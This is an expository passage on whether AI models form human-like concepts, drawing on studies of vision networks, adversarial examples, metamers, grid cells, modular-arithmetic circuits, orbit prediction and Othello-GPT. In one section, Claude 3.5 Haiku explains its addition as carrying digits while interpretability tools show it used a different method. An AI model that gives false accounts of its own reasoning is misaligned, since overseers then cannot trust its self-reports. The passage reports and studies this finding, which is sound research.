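Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as people. They then tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. This is a fair standard because it doesn't require a model to match an average that most people don't match either. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

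| Model | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's older PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely connected with sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How closely a feature was connected with sight explained 70 per cent of the differences in improvement between features for the GPT models, and 26 per cent for the Google models. A general increase in ability would probably not have followed this pattern, so the pictures seem to have helped. But Gemini didn't reach the human standard on any of the sensory features, so pictures were not enough on their own.

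Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely write about how they move, or some knowledge of movement may require a body. If people rarely write about it, videos and more detailed descriptions could give an AGI the missing knowledge. If a body is necessary, only a machine that acts in the world could learn this knowledge, and a robot with wheels and a gripper might still learn something different from what people know.

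Lacking a sense doesn't always lead to very different concepts. People blind from birth can have concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people, learned largely from language. Machines may also be able to learn in other ways what people learn through their senses. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study of thousands of smells in which chemically similar molecules tended to have similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only chemical information could predict the kind of description with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A machine with a chemical sensor could therefore learn something about which things smell alike to people.

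The instructions asked the models what human beings think about each word, so the ratings also test knowledge of people rather than experience. A model could correctly predict how strongly people associate roses with smell even if smell played no part in how it dealt with roses itself. The models' failure on movement shows that they lack some knowledge about people, but success would not have shown that they had a human concept of movement.

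### Broad categories, everyday categories and fine distinctions

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. According to Bollepally and colleagues, Chen Shani and colleagues found in 2025 that language models form broad categories resembling people's but miss finer distinctions such as typicality. Such a model would classify the same animals as birds that people do, but might not rate the robin as a better example than the penguin. This could matter for an instruction such as "build a house for birds", which most people would take to mean small birds that perch and fly.

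Vision networks perform worst at the other end of the scale. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked 473 people to find the odd one out in three types of set. Some sets contained three very different things, some contained three things of the same kind, and the rest tested whether people could tell where one category ended and another began.

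Networks trained to classify pictures, or to match them with text, did well on the boundaries between categories, agreeing with people 82 to 94 per cent of the time. A typical person agreed with the majority of other people 89 per cent of the time. For sets of very different things, a typical person agreed with the majority 62 per cent of the time, but the networks agreed only 36 to 57 per cent of the time, and the lowest score was barely better than guessing. For things of the same kind, most of the networks scored 46 to 58 per cent, against 66 per cent for people.

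The networks were therefore most human-like in distinguishing everyday categories, and less so in representing how those categories relate. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruit because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. It could recognise a lizard without representing it as more similar to a fish than to a leaf. This is consistent with comparisons between networks, which show that networks agree more about which items are most similar than about how all the items are arranged.

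Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two newer Gemini models, which had learned from both text and pictures. These did about as well as the better vision networks, or slightly better. Learning from language had not removed the difference between models and people.

### Adding human judgements

To make the networks more human-like, Muttenthaler and colleagues began with one vision network and the existing human answers about the 1,854 objects. They looked for a way to stretch, rotate and shift the network's representations so that it would reproduce people's choices. This adjusted network, the "teacher", then made a very large number of odd-one-out choices about other pictures. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's similarity judgments.

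After this training, the networks agreed with the majority of people 66 to 69 per cent of the time on sets of very different things, compared with 62 per cent for a typical person. The higher score doesn't mean the networks were more humanlike than people. Each person has some opinions that most others don't share, so a network trained on many people's choices can come closer to the majority than most individuals do. The networks also became uncertain about the sets that people took longer to decide on, which most of them had not been before.

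This result is evidence against expecting every capable vision network to judge similarity as people do. The original networks were good at recognising things, so they evidently didn't need to arrange categories the way people do. The developers had to add human judgements to produce that arrangement.

But the teacher needed only a simple adjustment that stretched and rotated its representation. This cannot add information, so the network must already have contained most of what it needed to imitate people's choices, but had given too much weight to some properties and too little to others. This supports the idea that different networks learn many of the same attributes but weight them differently. A reasonable default assumption is therefore that a network trained on pictures of our world contains the information needed for many human categories, but may not give much weight to the differences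 that matter to us.

The additional training also made the networks better at other tasks. When they learned a new category from a single labelled picture, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also made fewer errors on photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people don't. If the human arrangement is useful in general, more capable systems might develop it without such training. But the evidence that it is useful in general is limited, because people chose the tests, and most of them used human categories such as flowers, birds and pets. A network that organises concepts as people do would have an advantage in learning those categories even if another arrangement suited other tasks better.

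Many of the judgements that the vision networks lacked are already in a language model's training data. People write, for example, that lizards are animals and that tomatoes go in salads. An AGI that learned little from human writing would not have this advantage.

### Familiar things and typical people

The 1,854 objects in these comparisons all have common names, and people have written at length about most of them. A model may have been trained on text saying that dogs and wolves are closely related, so it could pair them even if it couldn't place an animal nobody has described. Researchers also chose the objects because people have concepts of them, so the task gives a model little chance to show distinctions that people don't make. Some of Gemini's or ChatGPT's unmatched dimensions might be such distinctions, but the named ones, such as "livestock", are easy for people to understand.

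The human participants are also a narrow sample. Most of the answers about objects came from English-speaking online crowdworkers, and the ratings of figurative language came from American students. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, so a model might match these participants more or less closely than it matches people in general.

Most of the models are also several generations old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. Better scores would not remove the uncertainty about unfamiliar cases. A model could agree with people about every set of three objects in the collection and still, unlike most people, group a robot dog with a toaster rather than a puppy.

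## How vision models can share human labels but not human cues

A network can label every ordinary photograph as people do and still rely on something in the photographs that people don't use. Training allows this because it rewards the right label regardless of which cues the network used. If most photographs of cows also show grass, a network that has learned to recognise grass will usually be right about cows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that ears or a tail are no more natural to a network as cues than any other equally predictive feature.

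Most of the best-known evidence about such cues dates from before 2025 and comes from old networks, so it is a better guide to what this kind of training can produce than to how well current systems see.

### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, classified that picture as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64 per cent, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

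People and four networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22 per cent of ResNet-50's. The other three networks ranged from 17 to 43 per cent. VGG-16, the network that relied more on appearance than people did in the odd-one-out comparison, had the lowest score.

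The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and texture alone is nearly enough to predict the labels. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of nine by nine pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 70 per cent of the photographs, compared with 93 per cent for ResNet-50.

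They then gave every photograph in the collection the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. It had the same design as the first network, so the design hadn't forced the first network to rely on texture. Another ResNet-50, trained on both collections and then further on the ordinary photographs, labelled ordinary photographs slightly more accurately than the original did. The ordinary photographs had always contained useful information about shape, but the original network could do well without it.

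Researchers were still trying to make convolutional networks rely on shape in January 2026, when *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) proposed changing the layers that combine neighbouring values. The tendency to rely on other cues may not extend to systems that also learn from text. Gemini's odd-one-out choices, for example, depended less on appearance than people's did.

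### Cues that people cannot see

People can at least see texture. Adversarial examples, slightly altered pictures that networks misjudge, suggest that networks also use cues that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many of these mistakes come from real patterns in the data rather than from simple malfunctions.

Their argument starts with a measure of how useful a cue is. Let y be the correct label of a picture x, with +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) be the value of some cue in that picture. Then

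usefulness = average of y × f(x)

over all the pictures. Suppose that each cue is always either +1 or −1. If the shape of the ears matches the label in 90 per cent of pictures, its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If some faint pattern in the pixels matches the label in 95 per cent, its usefulness is 0.9, so training has slightly more reason to favour the pattern.

Now suppose that somebody can add a small change, δ, to each picture and always picks the most harmful one:

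usefulness under attack = average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ)

No small change can reshape the ears, so their usefulness stays at 0.8. If a small change can always reverse the faint pattern, the pattern's usefulness falls to −1, and a network that relied on it alone would get every picture wrong. Ordinary training is based only on a cue's usefulness before any such change, so it doesn't penalise fragile cues.

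To find out whether such cues exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label at random for each picture in a collection. If a picture of a dog was assigned the label "cat", they altered it very slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. To a person, the pictures still looked ordinary, and most of the labels looked wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and labels, and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. If the alterations had only exploited faults in the first network, the second should have learned nothing about real cats.

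In another version, they changed the labels by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat" and every cat "ship", so the visible cues consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The table shows how often each network labeled unaltered pictures from two collections correctly.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
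| Altered pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. In the version with random labels, the alterations might have added a little visible evidence for the new label. Visible evidence can't explain the last row, because a network that had learned from what people can see would have called real dogs cats. The invisible cues must therefore be regularities that also occur in new photographs, and a network that uses them has learned something true about pictures of cats that people miss.

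This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Networks that learn from similar pictures are likely to pick up the same fragile cues. Ilyas and colleagues found that the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the altered pictures. Networks could therefore share a cue that people don't use, as with the seams in JPEGs.

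Researchers still disagree about how alien these cues are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the networks differ from people mainly in how much weight they give to a detail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the cues are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Even if it can't, the cues are good enough for labelling photographs, which is what the networks were trained to do.

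Some adversarial examples do seem to be faults. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one network's weights, unrelated to any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. Their experiment shows that real but invisible cues exist, but it doesn't show that every adversarial example depends on them.

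### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples show that networks react to things that people ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether networks also ignore things that people notice. They borrowed the idea of metamers from the study of colour, where the term means physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. For example, a screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and the mixture looks the same to people as pure yellow light.

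To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded its activations at one layer for a natural picture, such as a photograph of a dog. They then adjusted a picture of random noise until it produced almost the same activations at that layer. Each layer uses only the output of earlier layers, so the later layers matched too, and the network labelled the new picture a dog. If the network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise a dog, people should have seen a dog in the new picture as well.

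People usually didn't recognise the metamers when the researchers had matched one of the last layers. Across ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy fell nearly to chance (one in sixteen), and many of the pictures looked like noise. Late-layer metamers from two networks that recognised spoken words also sounded like noise to people, although the networks still identified the words.

Feather and colleagues found that neither training on labels nor texture bias was the cause. Networks that had learned without labels, by matching different crops of the same photograph, did about as badly, and so did networks trained on the repainted pictures. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training pictures, made the metamers easier to recognise, but the late-layer ones were still much harder to recognise than natural pictures.

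Four of the first five networks tested were among the eleven best at predicting brain activity at the time. A network can therefore resemble the brain in its response to natural pictures and still treat a noise-like image as a dog. This is a reason for caution about comparisons between networks and brains, which mostly use natural pictures.

Much of what each network ignored was specific to that network. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but found that metamers matched to several networks at once could look natural. This fits the earlier finding that the dimensions many networks share are the most brain-like.

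The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different one to find pictures that a network treats as the same. For late layers of standard networks, other networks identified these pictures far more often than they identified metamers, even though the pictures were less like the originals. Starting from noise, as the metamer method does, may therefore produce unusually strange examples. A camera would almost never record such a picture, so this difference between networks and people may rarely matter in ordinary use. But a network that recognised dogs just as people do would not classify the strange examples as dogs.

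### Seeing at several resolutions

People see dogs from near and far, sharply and blurred, while their eyes keep moving. A standard vision network learns from still pictures at a single resolution. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suspected that this difference helps explain why networks pick up cues that people don't use. They gave a network four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, and added random noise and small shifts in position. They also combined predictions from several layers, because a change that makes the last layers respond to the wrong object usually leaves the middle layers responding to the original one.

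The changes that altered this network's answer often made sense to people. A cloud became a mountain when the picture gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow. An elephant became a dinosaur when it turned green and grew spikes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also adjusted a plain grey square until the network classified it as an apple. Two other networks classified the result as an apple too, and it looked like one to people. When the researchers did the same with each of the other two networks, only the network they had used recognised the result as an apple.

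*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses this work as an example of convergence that depends on a learner's design. The work gives some support to both sides of the wider argument. The network learned from ordinary labelled photographs, without the human similarity judgements that Muttenthaler and colleagues had to add to theirs, so the photographs must already have contained human-like cues. But standard networks trained on the same photographs rely on other cues, and the human-like ones became prominent only after the researchers copied a feature of human eyes.

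The change in design helped less than it first seemed to. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a version of the network with stronger attacks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 62 per cent under the original attacks to 11 per cent under the new ones, and its accuracy on a similar collection with a hundred categories fell from 48 to 14 per cent. Only some of the changes to the pictures that fooled it still looked meaningful.

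Both results can be true because they involve changes of different sizes. For the cloud and the elephant, Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed each pixel to change by up to sixteen times the limit in the robustness tests. The network seems to have learned what makes a picture look more like a mountain to people, but it also kept some cues that people can't see. Still, a robot with a moving camera would see things at many sizes without anyone adding copies, which is some reason to expect its cues to be more human-like than those of a network trained on still photographs.

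### The brain's code for position

A dispute about navigation also depends on choices researchers made when building their networks. Rats have brain cells called grid cells. Each one becomes active at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular grid in which each point has six neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module share a pattern, shifted by a different amount for each cell, and the spacing of the pattern differs between modules. Animals appear to use grid cells for path integration, which means tracking their position by adding up their own movements.

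In a simplified example, a corridor has 15 positions, and two modules have three and five cells. One cell in each module is active at a time. Each step forward activates the next cell in each module, and after the last cell the first one becomes active again. The modules repeat every three and five steps, so each of the 15 positions has its own pair of active cells. This code needs only eight cells, whereas a code with one cell for each position would need 15.

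*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), by Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, reported that networks trained to navigate developed grid-like patterns similar to the brain's on their own. Andrea Banino and colleagues reported a similar result the same year. But Cueva and Wei's grids were often square, and other researchers later questioned whether Banino's were any more grid-like than smoothed random noise. It is therefore unclear whether learning to navigate is enough to produce the brain's code, which would be a striking case of a shared task leading to a shared representation.

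Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated square room (*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, 2022). Most learned to track it to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single grid-like unit was enough for a network to count as having them.

Whether the networks developed grids depended on the form in which they were trained to output their position. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids. Grids appeared only when each output unit had to respond to one place and be suppressed in a ring around it, and even then only with particular settings. The brain's place cells, which respond to particular locations, have no such ring, and they vary in the size and number of the areas they respond to. When the researchers gave the output units similar variety, the networks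 navigated just as well but the grids disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had, in effect, built the grids into the training target.

An earlier paper, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), also found that the details of training mattered. It tested four combinations of two training settings, and only one produced hexagonal grids.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had trained the networks with ringed outputs, published a rebuttal. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) later replicated their grid cells and produced similar ones with a learning rule closer to the brain's. The replication shows that the effect is real under those settings, but not that the brain's grid cells arise in the same way. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argued that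 the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin.

Dorrell and Whittington review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026). They don't think the need for particular settings is fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the unrealistic outputs a more serious problem. In their view, grid cells are the best code for a system that must do path integration and distinguish many positions with few neurons, whose activity cannot fall below zero. Networks trained under conditions like these, including one that Schaeffer helped to develop, have produced several modules of grid cells, as brains do. Dorrell and Whittington worked on this theory themselves, but Schaeffer's network gives it some independent support.

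If Dorrell and Whittington are right, learning to navigate is not enough to produce the brain's code, because the brain's limits matter too. When they gave their simulated systems more neurons than positions to distinguish, the best code was always the simple one with separate cells for separate places. An AGI with computing power to spare would therefore have less need for grid cells than a rat does. Even a network that has grid cells may not need them. In some trained networks, cells with striped patterns tracked position, and the networks could still navigate without their grid cells.

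## How models reach human answers by other methods

A network that navigates without grid cells does the same task as a rat by a different method. Networks can also do human tasks by different methods, and the difference may not show in their usual answers. Suppose one person converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, while another doubles the number and adds 30. At 10 degrees both get 50, and on most mild days their answers are within a degree or so of each other. At the boiling point of water, the second person's answer is 18 degrees too high. Somebody who knew which method each person used could have predicted this error before seeing their answers.

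### Adding on a clock face

Arithmetic is a good place to compare methods because researchers can work out exactly what a small network does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, where the count returns to zero after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized these but still got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

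The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the answer is 3.

A network has no hands to turn, so it does this with coordinates. It represents each number by the cosine of its angle, which is the point's height above the centre of the clock, and the sine, which is how far the point lies to the right. It then combines the coordinates using two rules from school trigonometry:

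cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. After rounding, the rules give a height of 0 and a distance to the right of 1, which is the position of the 3 on a clock.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring numbers would be easy to confuse. The network mainly used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On each circle, a possible answer scores 1 if it is at the calculated point and −1 if it is directly opposite. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles from the network's calculations, the network did no better than guessing. Removing everything else slightly improved its performance.

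Other networks also arrange numbers in circles when they learn this task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the pattern as robust across studies, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that outputs its answers as images. So different networks can learn the same method, even though almost nobody would add 8 and 7 that way.

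Researchers can also miss such a method by looking for the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains how a transformer does modular multiplication, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Suppose that number is 7. Repeatedly multiplying by 3 then gives the repeating list 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 6 by 4, add their positions in the list, third and fourth, to get 7. The list has six numbers, so the seventh position is the first again, and the answer is 3, the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. A network that puts the numbers round a circle in this order can multiply by adding angles. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks with the numbers in their usual order, which made the method look like a jumble.

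### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks could learn a different method from the same sums. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then find the point halfway between them. For 8 and 7, this point lies towards half past seven. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies towards half past one, exactly opposite. The halfway points of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the point. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, hence the paper's title.

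This method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish the two pairs using one circle, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. It avoids this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

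Both kinds of network could get every sum right, so their answers didn't show which method they used. The difference appeared when Zhong and colleagues removed some of the circles. With three left, a clock network still got every sum right, while a pizza network got 91 per cent of sums right. With only one left, the pizza network got 33 per cent right, and its mistakes depended on how far apart the two numbers were. Which method a network learned depended on details of its design, such as how much it could use attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. Many networks learned neither method. By a strict standard, only about a third of the single-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

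Later work disputes how different the methods are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs and also examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that "clock" and "pizza" networks at first represented pairs of numbers in almost the same way, which matched the pizza method. They concluded that the pure clock method doesn't arise naturally in practice. A design that received the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their representations, did form a different arrangement. It responded about equally strongly to every pair, so it should not have the pizza method's weakness.

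McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow one general strategy. Each group of units narrows down the possible answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups allow. Similarly, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10.

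Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how closely one looks, as Bechtel and Mundale argued about brains. The general strategy explains why all the networks can add, but researchers need the details to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

These small networks were trained only on arithmetic, whereas a language model is also trained on many explanations of how people add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59. They traced which features in its activations influenced which others, and tested such connections by suppressing or replacing features.

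Claude added 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One route estimated the size of the answer. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other route found the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

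When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But the researchers found the same two routes as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate process. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. A model can therefore give a human-like account of its method that is false.

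The method partly resembles ours, since many people also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. But it should lead to different mistakes. Somebody who forgets to carry will say that 36 and 59 make 85. Claude might give the same wrong answer if its estimate were too low, say 88, because 85 would then be the closest number ending in 5. A person can't forget to carry when adding 34 and 52, because there is nothing to carry, but Claude could still answer 76 instead of 86 if it estimated the sum at 80.

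Claude's last-digit feature also became active outside explicit sums, when Claude was about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, and 36 and 59 again give a number ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. Because Claude uses the feature in both sums and references, it is a concept in the sense used here, though few people have a separate concept of "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

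The researchers' tools let them find a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to report their successes. The result therefore shows that a model can add this way, but not how often models use such methods.

### Orbits without gravity

Predicting the movements of the planets is another task with more than one good method. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

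F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as another star passing close by.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. When they gave another model the planets' true masses, velocities and relative positions,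 the search found Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that accurate predictions don't require Newton's concepts. It is weaker evidence that transformers can't learn them, because the researchers presented the data in a way that made the task harder. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own code, so the network started with no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had never learned an accurate map of space, which it would have needed to calculate distances.

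Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, in a simpler simulation, and added small random errors so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. Networks given the last 100 positions learned Kepler's method. Their activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less precisely. Networks given only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions show a planet's speed and direction, and the force then determines how that movement will change. Fitting an ellipse from only two positions is difficult.

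People devised both methods, but the networks given more of the past predicted better and needed Newton's method less. An AGI with a very large memory might likewise do without explanations that people need. The probes in this study show only that the two-position networks contained information about forces, not that they could have applied Newton's law to a new problem, the ability that Vafa and colleagues tested for.

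### The current state of the Othello dispute

Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game from lists of moves, seems to be a counterexample, because its activations encode the board and changing those activations changes its moves. The evidence for this has become stronger. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar representations of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared what probes can read from Othello-GPT with what can be guessed from the list of moves without working out which discs changed colour. The evidence for a representation of the board was strongest when the probes labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. People see black and white discs, so even here the network's categories are not quite the ones they would expect.

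Researchers now disagree mainly about how the network works out the state of the board and what else it can do with that information. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reviews findings on both sides. Some researchers describe the network as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many special-purpose rules, such as a unit that responds to one kind of capture and updates the discs affected. These rules work well in most games. The probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low, though it rises to about 7 per cent near the end of a game.

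What a model learns also depends on the games it is trained on. Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, which reach a wide variety of positions. A version trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. It had probably learned which sequences good players use instead of how the board works.

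Vafa and colleagues also tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn something new. They trained the models further on small sets of examples in which the right answer depended only on the board, then checked whether the models gave the same answer for two games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.708. When they trained one type of model to reconstruct the board, its boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Two boards can allow the same moves even if one has more black discs, so a model that only has to find legal moves doesn't need to tell them apart.

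These findings are compatible. A network can represent the board well enough to choose its moves, and even rely on that representation, without using it to answer other questions. A person who understands Othello, by contrast, could say at once which colour has more discs. The theorem that competent agents must contain a model of their world doesn't rule out such a network, because it applies to agents that pursue many different long-term goals.

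### Human limits and machine costs

Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist, gives a general reason to expect differences like these. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argues that short lives, limited computation and slow communication shape human thought.

People have little time, so they must learn from few examples. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion words and pieces of words, which would take someone more than 5,000 years to say aloud. People also have only one brain each, so they break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube need around 50 moves and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side. A computer with an enormous table of solutions can solve it in at most 20 moves without intermediate goals. Finally, people depend on language and teaching because they can't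 copy the contents of one brain into another, whereas one machine can copy what it has learned directly to another.

The school method of addition fits this explanation well. It lets someone with a pencil work on one column at a time and remember only a single carried digit. Claude can do many calculations at once, so it doesn't need to add the columns in order.

But machines have limits too, since computing costs money, networks have a fixed size, and training often penalizes large weights. In the clock experiment, this penalty removed the memorized answers once the network had a general method, and the delayed improvement didn't occur without any such pressure. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles a network needs grows very slowly with the size of the clock, so the general method is also compact. Griffiths himself expects machines to resemble us where they face the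 same constraints, such as when they have to learn a new user's habits from a few examples.

Models may have reason to learn compact methods, but those methods need not be human ones. Adding angles is a much more compact method than memorizing thousands of sums, but people don't add that way. A machine would have reason to use our methods only if the same things were hard for it as for us.

### Whether larger models use more general methods

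Recent work suggests that larger models rely less on shortcuts. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, examined how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, models tended to choose the name they had seen more often, in this case France, which appeared about three times as often as Brazil in the training data. Next, they favoured whichever name came first or last in the question. Some of them later began to compare the actual sizes. A model with 32 billion parameters went through all three stages on ordinary text, but models with 163 million parameters never got past the shortcuts on ordinary text alone. Within the larger model's family, which ranges from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the stages that appeared depended on both the task and the model's size.

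The small models learned the correct method when Chan and colleagues added enough examples of such comparisons to the training text. Even then, the models were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. Choosing the more common name often works because larger countries tend to appear more often in text, so ordinary questions would seldom reveal this shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar trend across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features for the same text in English, French and Chinese more often than a smaller model did. A single concept of "small" for every language is more compact than a separate one for each, and closer to what a bilingual person seems to have.

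Greater generality can also make a model less like us. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) tested models on "impossible languages", which researchers make by altering real ones in ways that no human language is thought to allow. Small models did poorly with the altered grammar, but models with billions of parameters did well, apparently because they relied more on meaning. If people can't learn such languages, the larger models are less human-like in this respect.

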